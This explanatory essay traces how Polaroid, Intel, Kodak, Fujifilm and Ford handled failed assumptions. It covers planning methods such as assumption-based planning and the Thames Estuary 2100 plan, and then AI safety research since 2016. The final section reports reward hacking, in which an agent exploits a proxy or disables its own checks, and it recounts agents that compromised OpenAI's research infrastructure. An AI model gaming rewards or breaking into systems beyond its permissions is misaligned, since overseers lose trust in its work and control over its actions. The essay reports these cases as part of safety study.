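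In the mid-1980s Polaroid's digital group began work on a digital version of the instant camera, code-named PIF, for "printing in the field." Neither image capture nor printing was good enough yet, so the group turned to a digital camera that did not print. By 1993 it had a working prototype with a resolution of about a million pixels, arguably the first made for consumers.

Polaroid's senior managers objected that a camera without film had no way of making money. In Routes2Market (2009), a recruit from outside the company recalls telling them that the profit would have to come from hardware and being asked, "Where's the film?" The managers won, and the digital group had to work on an X-ray machine instead, which failed. Polaroid sold its microelectronics laboratory to MIT in 1993 and did not launch a digital camera until 1996, at a price of $3,000 to $5,000. By 1997 digital imaging had lost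 $120–130 million, and more than 90% of Polaroid's revenue still came from established products.

Kasper Instruments had failed because its engineers misunderstood a new machine. Polaroid's engineers could build a digital camera, but according to the passage on Routes2Market, the company lacked the ability to make electronics cheaply, develop products quickly and sell digital equipment. It needed those skills to profit from hardware, but managers who expected to profit from film had little reason to pay for them. By the mid-1990s, a manager who doubted that Polaroid could make money from digital cameras may well have been right, partly because earlier managers had shared that doubt and had not developed the necessary skills.

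Polaroid's leaders believed that cameras earn little and that people would go on buying something for every picture they took. Kodak's later experience supports the first claim, but the second was the technical assumption that failed. The leaders could defend the claim about cameras with decades of accounts, which may be why they did not examine the claim about film more closely.

Tripsas and Gavetti published their study of Polaroid in 2000, a year before it went bankrupt. They could see its poor results in digital products but did not know that the company would fail, so their account is less open to the charge of hindsight than most histories of failed companies.

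Polaroid kept both its aim and its means of pursuing it. Its laboratories had moved to a new technology, but the company still planned to make its money from consumables. In a statement to customers during bankruptcy, which appears in F2-eZine's *Content Archive #9* (2002), Polaroid promised to keep making instant film products and expressed high hopes for instant digital printing. The strategy therefore lasted about as long as the original company, though some of the company's skills lasted longer. Former Polaroid employees developed a paper containing layers of dye crystals for small printers that work with digital cameras and phones. Their business became a separate company, Zink Imaging, in 2005.

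### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel launched the first dynamic random-access memory chip, or DRAM, in 1970. A DRAM stores a computer's working data and needs constant refreshing to hold it. According to Burgelman's (1991) teaching case, *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's*, Intel thought of itself as "the DRAM company." It also made microprocessors, which put a computer's central processing unit on a single chip, but at first it sold them for minor uses and paid them little attention.

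Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, explains how Intel made money in the 1970s. The company was the first to sell complicated new chips, charged high prices for them, and moved on to the next generation when competitors copied them. Its factories were inefficient. The yield, or share of chips that worked, was typically only 10–20%, and workers used the equipment about a fifth of the time. High prices covered the waste, and annual sales rose from $4.2 million in 1970 to $854.6 million in 1980.

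This depended on the assumption that being first mattered more than manufacturing well. Once the industry settled on a standard design for DRAMs, a company could gain little by inventing a better one. Companies competed on production instead, where Japanese firms were stronger. In 1986 their average yield was about 75%, against 60% for American firms making similar chips. If a wafer costs the same to process in both countries, each working chip costs a fifth less at the higher yield. The Japanese firms cut their prices, and Intel's profit on memory shrank.

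Intel's official strategy was still to focus on memory chips, but its method of allocating factory capacity was already moving the company away from them. Innovation Zen's *Strategy and Resource Allocation* (2006) describes how production managers met every month to divide capacity between products according to expected sales and gross margin (price minus production cost). The sales and finance departments supplied the figures, so the managers did not have to agree about the future of memory chips.

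Suppose a factory can process 1,000 wafers a month and customers would buy up to 800 wafers' worth each of memory chips and microprocessors. A wafer of memory chips costs $400 to make and sells for $1,000, a margin of $600. A wafer of microprocessors has a margin of $500. The managers give 800 wafers to memory and the other 200 to microprocessors. Then Japanese competition pushes the memory price down to $700, which cuts the margin to $300. At the next meeting, the managers give 800 wafers to microprocessors and 200 to memory. The factory now mainly makes microprocessors, although nobody has proposed leaving the memory business.

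Robert Burgelman, a management scholar at Stanford, set out this argument in *Fading Memories* (1994), the main study of Intel's exit. As Lécuyer summarises it, middle managers in effect chose to leave the DRAM market in 1983 and 1984 by giving capacity to microprocessors. The chief executive, Gordon Moore, and the president, Andrew Grove, later endorsed the choice and moved engineers to microprocessors as well. Until then, engineers could still be designing memory chips that the factories had less and less room to make, because the monthly rule governed factories and not research. Burgelman's follow-up, *Progress model of strategic business exit* (1996), mapped how different levels of management had redirected money and skills towards better opportunities.

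By 1984 Intel's share of the DRAM market had fallen to roughly 1%, according to FAB's *From memory to microprocessors*. Its profits dropped from $198 million that year to less than $2 million in 1985, according to *Fortune* figures quoted in Granneman's *Intel's ups and downs*. In mid-1985 Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said a new chief executive would get Intel out of memories, and Grove suggested that they do it themselves. Grove had in effect asked whether someone starting afresh would choose the same means. Intel closed eight factories, cut 7,200 jobs and lost $173 million in 1986.

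The rule seems to have worked because Intel met two conditions that many companies cannot. It made memory chips and microprocessors in the same factories, so managers could switch capacity from one to the other within months, and microprocessors were already earning more when memory prices fell. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, also thinks a profitable and growing microprocessor business made the exit easier. A margin rule works against a new product that does not yet earn much. If the Japanese firms had challenged Intel in memory chips ten years earlier, managers at the same meetings might have given microprocessors very little capacity.

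Lécuyer doubts that choosing the right product was enough to save Intel. Intel had licensed Japanese firms to make its microprocessors, so it could have lost that market in the same way. In 1985 Moore and Grove decided that Intel would be the only supplier of its new 386 microprocessor, which let it control the price. The two men had been slow to recognise the problem in their factories and had at first attributed Japanese success to subsidies, cheap capital and a closed home market. After the crisis the new head of manufacturing, Craig Barrett, adopted Japanese methods and standardised the plants, and by the early 1990s they were as productive as those of Intel's main Japanese competitors. Lécuyer calls this reform necessary for Intel's recovery, though not its only cause. By 1992 Intel was the largest chipmaker in the world.

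If Intel's aim was to lead the memory market, it dropped both its aim and its means, but if the aim was to sell advanced chips at high margins until others copied them, it kept the aim and replaced the product. The broader wording describes what Intel actually did in the 1970s, so it is more than a convenient reinterpretation. But Intel was also called "the DRAM company", and losing that name was evidently painful. The company and its skill in designing and making complex chips survived, but its memory strategy did not.

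### Kodak and Fujifilm

Kodak's managers constantly tracked how quickly digital pictures were replacing film, according to *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (Shih, 2016). Shih ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, so he has a reputation to defend, but he also knew what its managers were doing. He says they avoided discussing film's decline in public because they feared that shops would stop giving film shelf space, and that critics mistook their silence for ignorance. Most accounts say Kodak ignored digital photography, which Shih calls wrong. *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova, 2023) notes that both practitioners and academics have tended to blame inertia.

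Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975 and later invested heavily in image sensors. From the mid-1990s to 2003 it ran its digital business as a separate division, an arrangement that disruption theorists often recommend. Management experts had advised this to free the digital business from the habits of the film business. The separation worked as intended, and the division became a market leader in digital cameras.

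Leading the market in digital cameras was worth much less than leading in film. Colour film was extremely difficult to make. Machines coated rolls of plastic 60 inches wide with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, at 300 feet a minute and in the dark. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could seriously compete with Kodak. BetaNews' *How Kodak and Polaroid fell victim to the dark side of innovation* quotes a Kodak senior vice president who joked that it was hard to find anything legal with margins like those of colour photography. Digital cameras, however, were made of components that any good engineer could buy. Hundreds of firms entered the business and margins fell, and then phones with built-in cameras took most of the market.

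Kodak also had to shrink its film business, which was difficult. A plant with fixed costs of $100 million a year adds $1 to the cost of each roll if it makes 100 million rolls, but $5 if it makes 20 million. If the company raises the price, more customers switch to digital. Film also expires, so Kodak could not make several years' supply at once. Shih remembers a year's sales of one type of film falling below a single production batch. Cinema film covered much of the factories' cost until cinemas switched to digital projection.

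A quick exit from film might have avoided some of this, but Kodak would have given up billions of dollars in profit with nothing to replace it. On these figures, running film down slowly while building a digital business looks sensible. According to Shih, however, Kodak's managers did not fully recognise that people with digital cameras would print far fewer pictures. Printing had been a major source of profit for shops and part of what kept them loyal to Kodak.

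In 2003 Kodak merged its digital and film divisions. It then spent heavily on inkjet printers, where HP, Canon and Epson were already established, and abandoned consumer printers after going bankrupt in 2012. Until then it had kept its aim of leading in consumer pictures but had twice changed how it pursued that aim. A much smaller Kodak came out of bankruptcy in 2013 and sold commercial printing, while its British pension plan took over the consumer film business. The company survived under its own name but gave up its strategy of leading consumer photography.

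Fujifilm faced the same collapse in film sales. Shih credits it with successfully applying its knowledge of organic chemistry and high-speed coating to other complicated materials. It went on to make products including protective films for liquid-crystal screens, cosmetics and medicines. Fujifilm kept many of its means but replaced their justification, as the March of Dimes did when it turned from polio to birth defects. The new justification does not look like an excuse, because coating a film evenly with thin layers is useful for screens whether or not anyone takes photographs. The company and its skills survived, but they no longer depended on photographic film.

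Kodak had also tried to diversify, spending billions on new businesses between the 1970s and the 1990s, including pharmaceuticals and copiers. In 1994 it spun off Eastman Chemical, which became a major maker of industrial chemicals, fibres and plastics, so some of Kodak's chemical expertise did well in another company. Shih thinks that following Fujifilm would have meant giving up a great consumer business, which few managers would have done in the 1990s. With only two companies to compare, it is hard to know how much of Fujifilm's success came from a better strategy and how much from choosing materials that happened to sell.

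### Ford's electric vehicles

On 15 December 2025 Ford announced that it would take about $19.5 billion in charges, mostly from cutting back its plans for electric vehicles. Such charges are usually mostly write-downs, in which a company lowers the recorded value of factories, tools and other assets because it no longer expects them to earn as much. Only about $5.5 billion of Ford's total was cash it still had to pay. The remaining $14 billion or so was mostly sunk cost, the kind of loss that people who escalate their commitment avoid admitting.

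Ford (2025) said it was dropping some of its larger electric vehicles because of lower demand than expected, high costs and changes in regulation. It cancelled a new electric truck and replaced a planned electric van for North America with petrol and hybrid models. It also stopped making the F-150 Lightning, the electric version of its pickup. The next Lightning will have electric motors that drive the wheels and an engine that generates electricity to extend its range.

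The electric pickup worked and people bought it, so the technology did not fail as the self-defending bomber's had. Ford was wrong mainly about a commercial assumption, that enough people would pay enough for large electric vehicles to make them profitable. Behind this was a technical assumption that batteries would become cheap enough for a vehicle of that size. A large truck needs a large battery, so Ford's "high costs" are partly a technical matter.

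Policy also changed. The federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars ended in September 2025, and the government was relaxing its emissions rules. But some evidence suggests that policy was not the only cause of the write-down. Bloomberg's *Ford to Take $19.5 Billion in Charges Tied to EV Overhaul* (2025) reported that the electric business had struggled for years to make a profit. When Ford announced the charges, it also dropped a planned electric van for Europe, where American rules and tax credits did not apply. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that electric cars costing $30,000 to $35,000 were still doing well in America without subsidies, while customers had found $75,000 electric trucks interesting but too expensive, according to Fortune (2026). If the end of the subsidies were the whole explanation, demand for the cheaper cars should have fallen too, since $7,500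 is a larger share of a smaller price.

Policy still mattered, and Ford expects it may matter again. In an earnings call transcribed by AllMind AI, Farley described the company's new low-cost electric platform as a "hedge against a potential regulation snapback." Properly separating the effects of policy and customer demand would require an estimate of how many large electric vehicles Ford would have sold if the old rules and tax credits had continued. Farley's remarks do not include one, and he has an obvious interest in presenting the change as a response to customers.

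Ford's response includes several of the four outcomes. It kept the aim of selling electric vehicles at a profit but replaced the means, moving from large trucks to smaller, cheaper models, the first due in 2027. At its Tennessee site it dropped the electric truck and will make petrol trucks instead. In Kentucky it plans to use spare battery capacity for systems that store electricity for data centres and the grid, which keeps the means and replaces the justification. Someone starting afresh might not have chosen a factory designed for car batteries, but Ford already owned one with spare capacity. It expects to spend about $2 billion over two years on the storage business, which makes sense if storage can earn a good return on that $2 billion. Ford also still intends to be carbon neutral by 2050, but we can infer little about these decisions from such a distant aim.

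Ford survived easily because its petrol vehicles and commercial customers covered the losses on electric cars. Fortune reported that the electric business had an operating loss of $4.8 billion in 2025, and Electrek reported that Ford expected it to lose another $4–4.5 billion in 2026. Ford hopes it will make a profit by 2029, which gives outsiders a date by which to judge it. If affordable electric cars sell well, the years of losses may look like the cost of learning to make them. If they don't, the platform Ford announced in 2025 may look like escalation of commitment on a smaller scale.

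### Control of resources and beliefs about profit

In each of these companies, the people who controlled the resource needed for the next step had more influence than the people who understood the technology. Polaroid's engineers had a large research budget, but senior managers decided which products to launch. At Intel, middle managers controlled factory capacity and could act on margins before their superiors accepted what the margins meant. Kodak's digital division could develop and sell cameras, but it could not make them as profitable as film. Research spending is therefore a poor guide to strategy, as it was among the makers of chip-printing machines.

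Intel also tested its beliefs about profit routinely, because its monthly figures showed whether memory was still the best use of a factory. Polaroid's executives used their belief about film to decide which products reached the market, so they rarely saw evidence against it. But current margins can also mislead. At Kodak in 1995, they would have strongly favoured film, and correctly for that year. Kodak needed to know how long film would remain profitable, which it couldn't learn from a monthly report. Ford had the opposite problem, because its electric trucks were losing money and it had to judge whether that would ever change.

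A simpler explanation is that Intel had a more profitable product to move to and the photographic companies did not. Microprocessors earned more than memory, whereas digital cameras earned less than film and lost much of their market to phones within a few years. On this view, even if Polaroid's managers had abandoned their belief about film in 1993, the company could still have gone bankrupt, perhaps a few years later than it did. This is plausible because Kodak built the digital business that Polaroid refused to build and went bankrupt anyway. Polaroid might have used a head start better than Kodak did, but there is little reason to think camera sales could have replaced its film profits.

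How easily a company could reuse its factories and skills also mattered. Intel could make microprocessors on the same lines as memory, and Fujifilm could coat other materials, but neither film nor the machines that made it were any use for digital cameras. This fits Tushman and Anderson's finding that established firms do better when a change builds on what they already know. Ease of reuse also predicts most of the outcomes without reference to managers' beliefs. Those beliefs may still explain why Polaroid kept its prototype from consumers, but they are a less convincing explanation for the company's collapse.

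Hiring a chief executive from outside should have helped Kodak and Polaroid if their main obstacle was the habits of long-serving executives. Kodak hired George Fisher from Motorola and later Antonio Perez from HP, but neither could replace the lost revenue from film, according to Braden Kelley's *What Should Kodak Have Done?* Polaroid appointed Gary DiCamillo from Black & Decker in 1995, but Boston Magazine's *Losing Focus* (2006) reports complaints that he surrounded himself with Polaroid veterans, so his appointment was a weak test of this explanation. Former employees also blamed the heavy debt that Polaroid had taken on to fight off a takeover. A company with large interest payments cannot easily give up a profitable product for one that may lose money for years, even if everyone there agrees that the old product is finished.

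## Planning methods that expect assumptions to fail

An internal report at Polaroid forecast that amateur photographers would print only the pictures they wanted, but the company kept planning to rely on film sales for its income. Managers can easily ignore a forecast that does not require them to act. Since the late 1980s, planners have developed methods meant to turn such warnings into decisions. In these methods, an organisation lists the assumptions its plan depends on, decides in advance what would show that one of them was failing, and prepares a response.

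### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose planners had been projecting current trends as far as 30 years ahead. Dewar and colleagues thought trends were too unreliable over that long a period, so they started from what the Army already planned to do. Their five-step method is for checking an existing plan rather than writing a new one.

1. List the assumptions, including those nobody has written down.
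2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers.
3. Set signposts for those assumptions.
4. Take shaping actions, which are attempts to control whether an assumption holds.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

In his 2002 book, Dewar illustrates the last two steps with someone who plans to drive an unreliable car to a dinner date. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge.

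The second step is difficult because people tend to imagine the future as more of the present. To counter this, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts at RAND to imagine that they had just woken from a 30-year sleep and had to guess the Army's new role. Each expert could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. A question about whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield, for example, showed that the expert thought this could change. The researchers matched such questions to the Army's assumptions and selected four pairs for further work, though they had no systematic procedure for the matching.

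Suppose Polaroid had tried this in about 1985. (The figures and actions here are invented, and hindsight makes it much easier to choose the right assumption.) Its list might have included the assumptions that the courts would keep Kodak out of instant photography and that customers would buy something for every picture they took. If Kodak had stayed in the market, Polaroid would have sold less film but could have kept its basic plan. If customers had stopped paying for each picture, selling cameras at or below cost would have lost money. The second assumption was therefore load-bearing, and the company's own report described how it could fail.

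As a signpost, Polaroid could have surveyed owners of early electronic cameras every year and agreed to reconsider its plan if they printed fewer than half their pictures. Its project to build a digital camera with a built-in printer was in effect a shaping action, because it might have kept people printing. As a hedge, the company could have learned to make electronics cheaply and sold a few cameras at a profit years before it needed to.

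The method might still have failed at Polaroid. Dewar and colleagues make planners responsible for identifying threats but leave the choice of actions to the organisation's leaders, and Polaroid's leaders believed in film. With a list of assumptions, they would have had to reject the warning openly, which is some improvement, but they would still have had no other product as profitable as film.

A useful signpost also has to be clear and hard to fake. Public demonstrations of the technology rivals would need to defeat American long-range weapons give some warning, and the usual delay before an army deploys new technology gives a rough timetable. Political changes are harder to recognise. The Army's planners wanted to know whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, but a workshop could not find any single event that would show this. Some assumptions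 fail without warning, as when anti-tank weapons surprised armies in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. When an assumption could fail this way, Dewar and colleagues recommend hedging immediately.

They also describe a signpost that apparently worked. In the 1980s the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, on the assumption that gas prices would hold up. Those prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of the market. Shell's planners imagined a Soviet thaw that would end the limit, and identified people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The account, which comes from a book by Peter Schwartz, gives no details of Shell's response. It shows that the planners recognised the change, but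 not that they made a better investment because of it.

### Discovery-driven planning

A plan for a new venture may consist almost entirely of guesses. *Discovery-Driven Planning* (McGrath and MacMillan, 1995) proposes a method for such ventures. Planners start with the profit they need and work backwards to what would have to be true for the venture to earn it. They then test those assumptions in stages, and the company releases more money only as the venture passes each milestone. In one of the paper's examples, Euro Disney's planners expected guests to stay in its hotels for four days, but the park had far fewer rides than Disney World in Florida, and guests stayed for about two.

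Suppose a company wants a new device to make £2 million a year in profit, and requires profit to be 20% of sales. If the device sells for £50, the company must sell 200,000 a year, for £10 million, and spend no more than £8 million. If one salesperson can sell 2,000 a year and costs £60,000, the company needs 100 salespeople, who will cost £6 million. That leaves £2 million for manufacturing, or £10 per device. If the engineers cannot make it for £10, the company can stop before building anything.

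If they can, the company might next hire two salespeople for three months, for £30,000. If they sold at only half the expected rate, the company would need 200 salespeople, costing £12 million a year in total, which is more than its total sales. The trial would have saved it from building a factory for a product it could not sell profitably.

Planners who use this method pay for the information that makes waiting valuable in Dixit and Pindyck's model. It works best when a small trial resembles the full business, as it may for sales visits but not for a missile defence. The first line of the calculation can also be based on an old belief. If Polaroid's managers had required a digital camera to earn the same margin as film, they would have rejected it at the start, and the method would have seemed to support their decision.

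### The Thames plan

Flood engineers cannot test a barrier cheaply and may need decades to build one. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (Haasnoot et al., 2013) suggests that planners first identify the conditions in which each measure would no longer be effective. They then map which measures could follow it, so that an early choice does not rule out a later one they may need. Finally, they set triggers, the readings at which the next measure must begin.

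The trigger has to allow for construction time. A wall might cope with 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and take 15 years to replace. If the sea rises 6 millimetres a year, work on the replacement must start when the rise reaches 51 centimetres. If the sea rises twice as fast, work must start at 42 centimetres. The trigger therefore itself depends on an assumption about the rate of rise, which planners have to keep checking.

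The best-known plan of this kind covers the Thames Estuary. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London, has operated since 1982, and its builders meant it to last until 2030, according to the IET, an engineering institution. Its operators close it when a high tide would spill over the river walls upstream. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and obstruct shipping, so the government's Environment Agency set a limit of 50 a year on average. Raising the walls upstream reduces the number of closures because the river can then rise further before the gates must close.

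The Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012, with a check every five years and a full review every ten. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports on the ten indicators the agency monitors, and *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what the agency changed after the first full review.

| Action | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
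| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new Barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The review changed decisions even though no trigger had been reached. Sea level at Southend had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, roughly as the original plan projected. The number of Barrier closures varied so much from year to year that the Environment Agency could find no statistically significant increase. There had been more than five closures in only eight of the years since 1982, but there were 50 in one of them, 2013–14. In 2021 the agency expected to raise the upstream walls earlier, mainly because it had adopted a higher official projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of ordinary spring tides. It later brought forward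 the decision on the Barrier so that there would be more time for planning and approval.

The scheduled review seems to have mattered, along with a limit that engineers could use to turn a new projection into a new date. Waiting for a clear trend in closures might have left too little time to build. A competent authority without an adaptive plan might also have responded to the new projections, and there is no comparable case to test this against. The Environment Agency kept its aim and its means but changed the timetable. The 2012 plan had favoured two options for the Barrier, but the agency found in the review that the costs and benefits of all the options had moved closer together, and it kept every option open.

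Rosanes reports, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, that senior officials at the agency told the Financial Times the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The 2023 plan allows 30 years from choosing a replacement to having it in operation. If the work takes that long, a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 must be chosen between 2020 and 2030, so the 2040 deadline is too late. Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, cites the same newspaper's report that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. If that figure is an average, the Barrier would reach its limit 15 years before the upstream walls are due to be higher.

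Money will make the decision harder. The IET reports the newspaper's estimate that a replacement would cost at least £20 billion. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* had put the cost of the whole plan until 2100, including a new barrier, at about £16.2 billion, although the two figures may use different price levels. So far the agency has said publicly only that it is assessing its options. It has kept up its reviews, with some delay. In April 2023 it published the plan due in 2022, and *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) shows that in August 2026 it added a summary of the next monitoring review, which was planned for 2025.

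### Binding and flexible plans

The Barrier was built to hold back tides, but its operators have also been using up closures on river floods to protect homes further upstream, according to the Environment Agency's *West London Communities Information Page*. Each of those closures may have been sensible on the day, but together they wear out the gates, and the agency now says that continuing the practice would make the Barrier too unreliable for its original purpose. A strict rule against closing for river floods would have prevented this, but it would also have left homes to flood in years when the Barrier had plenty of closures to spare.

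Any plan with triggers requires a choice between binding the organisation to act and leaving it free to revise the plan. A law, a contract or a public promise that would be damaging to break makes it harder for managers to back out when a trigger is inconvenient, but it may also force them to follow a rule whose technical assumption has become false. Managers who remain free to revise the plan can use what they learn, but they can also find excuses not to act. Anthropic faced this choice when it replaced some binding commitments on AI safety with public but non-binding goals.

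A hypothetical example shows when a binding rule is better than a flexible one. A chemical company says it will shut a plant for repairs when a corrosion gauge reaches a certain reading. A needless shutdown wastes £10 million, and skipping a necessary one costs £30 million more than the shutdown would have. There is a probability q that a new coating on the pipes has made the gauge misleading. Under a binding rule, the company always shuts the plant at that reading, so its mistakes cost an average of £10 million × q. Under a flexible rule, managers recognise a misleading gauge, but there is a 20% chance that they will talk themselves out of a necessary shutdown. Their mistakes cost an average of 0.2 × £30 million × (1 − q), or £6 million × (1 − q). The binding rule is therefore better when q is below 0.375.

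The binding rule is cheaper when q is below 37.5%, and the flexible rule is cheaper when q is above that. If managers gave in to temptation half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the binding rule would be cheaper until q reached 60%.

Technical change makes q grow. Suppose the gauge is reliable when the company adopts the rule and has a 5% chance of becoming misleading each year. The binding rule is still better after nine years but worse after ten. If the chance is 20% a year, the rule is better for only two years. This is a reason to give binding rules an expiry date, and to set it much earlier where the technology changes quickly.

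The company could also let an outside inspector waive the rule. Suppose the inspector costs £0.5 million, recognises a misleading gauge 80% of the time, and wrongly waives a necessary shutdown 5% of the time. The table shows the average cost of each arrangement in millions of pounds.

| Chance that the gauge is misleading | Binding rule | Managers decide | Inspector decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2.05 |
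| 30% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.15 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.25 |

The inspector is worth paying for unless the rule is very likely to be right. These figures depend on the inspector being competent and hard to influence, and a company may struggle to find someone like that. Economists have also studied rules that bind only in part. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who is tempted to overspend but may discover a good reason to spend. Under certain conditions, the best rule in the model sets a minimum amount of saving and lets the person decide whether to save more.

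When an organisation changes its rule, outsiders need a way to tell whether it has learned something or is doing what is convenient. This is easier if the organisation stated beforehand what evidence would justify a change. The direction of the changes also helps. On the Thames, the agency moved two deadlines earlier, which brings forward expensive work. It also kept the original date for the first work downstream, although the new projections and tide estimates, taken alone, might have allowed a delay. An organisation looking for excuses would probably have chosen later dates.

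### Evidence that the methods work

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from their developers. Dewar reports that planners have used assumption-based planning in all four main American armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district, and businesses ranging from a small shop to a Fortune 100 company. Many of these applications were confidential. Dewar acknowledges that the surprises a method has prevented are hard to count, and offers two examples instead.

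In 1987 Dewar's team found that a proposed Army doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to stress the importance of that lead, and the assumption then became more secure. In late 2000 the team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly considered one. The team found a hidden assumption in both cases, but neither case shows that the method led to a better outcome. Dewar is unusually frank about such limits, and recalls that his was the only presentation at a 1995 symposium on planning methods to discuss a method's weaknesses.

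Better evidence would come from organisations that published their assumptions and signposts in advance, as Google DeepMind has done with the assumptions behind its AI safety research. Researchers could then count how many assumptions failed, how many of those failures were detected through signposts, and how often the organisations acted in response. They would still need to compare these organisations with similar ones that had not used the method, since organisations willing to publish a list may be better run in other ways.

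The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a related method in very small firms. In *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, Camuffo, Cordova, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) gave 116 Italian start-ups similar business training, but taught a randomly chosen group to state the assumptions behind their ideas as hypotheses and test them rigorously. These founders performed better than the others and were more likely to switch to a different idea. This supports testing assumptions early, but a founder with a few months' work behind an idea can change it far more easily than Polaroid could, with its factories, debts and thousands of employees who knew how to make film.

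## Safety research programmes designed for earlier kinds of AI

In the mid-2010s, many AI researchers expected the most advanced systems to come from reinforcement learning. Programs had recently learned to play video games and the board game Go partly by trying moves and collecting rewards, and more powerful versions seemed likely to act in the wider world in much the same way. People who worried about safety designed their research for systems of this kind. But language models, which learned by predicting text and at first only produced text, then became the most advanced systems.

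The older expectation was only partly wrong. By 2022 developers were using reinforcement learning to make language models more helpful, and from 2024 they used far more of it to teach them to reason. They also gave the models access to computers and set them long tasks. The leading systems of 2026 are therefore agents trained with rewards, although they are first trained to predict text. A researcher who in 2021 dropped everything designed for reinforcement learning would have repeated the mistake of the forecasters who dismissed optical lithography.

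### Five problems from 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to move discussion from speculation about superintelligence to problems researchers could already test. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five ways an AI system might cause an accident.

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
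- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for an office free of messes disables its own vision so that it won't find any.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: while experimenting with ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

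Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to grow as reinforcement learning improved and AI systems became more autonomous. They also noted that some of the problems make sense only for reinforcement learning, so part of the list might have become irrelevant when the field shifted to language models.

Reward hacking returned almost unchanged. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists it among ten common failures of language models and defines it as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. Distributional shift also returned, under the broader name of generalisation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist at OpenAI, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment (getting an AI system to try to do what people intend). He says that models increasingly meet situations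 unlike those in their training, and that nobody can be sure how they will act.

Side effects and safe exploration mattered little while language models only answered questions, but became important again once models could act. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether agents take destructive actions, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down the service it used for training. Because the agents broke into real computers before they were released, the incident is fairly close to the safe exploration example of a cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting.

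The remedies proposed in 2016 have lasted less well than the problems. One was to penalise an agent for changing its environment. The simplest penalty measures how far the present state is from the starting state, but it would make the agent resist every change, including changes that people make. The penalty could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing would be dangerous if the agent were a robot carrying a heavy box. Another idea was to limit an agent's influence, measured in bits of information, but a button that cuts the power to a million homes would count as only one bit.

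Developers of language models rely more on permissions, isolated computers and training in acceptable behaviour. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text by people who value things like vases, so it can probably recognise that breaking one is bad without a formula that penalises it. It might still break the vase if training has rewarded speed heavily enough.

The survival of the whole list is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because Amodei and colleagues defined an accident so broadly. Their definition, a system producing "harmful and unexpected results" when its designer intended something else, would cover failures of almost any technology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately address. Reward hacking is stronger evidence, because the 2016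 paper described a specific mechanism that later appeared in a different kind of system.

### Learning from human preferences

People can easily recognise a good backflip, but they struggle to write down a reward for doing one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents using human judgements of their behaviour instead of a hand-written reward.

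1. The agent acts, and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward predictor adjusts its estimates to fit the choices people have made so far.

If the predictor gives two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the method takes the chance that a person prefers the first to be

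e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With estimated rewards of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the chance that the person picks the first is 73%. The calculation also includes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the figure to about 71%. If the person picks the second clip, the predictor lowers its estimate for the first and raises its estimate for the second.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, hiding the real score from the agent. For the robots they used 700 comparisons, which took under an hour at three to five seconds each. The agents learned most of the tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of human feedback, and on some tasks they did better than agents trained on the real score. Teaching a backflip took about an hour of feedback. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, because otherwise the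 agent could exploit weaknesses in the reward predictor, a form of reward hacking.

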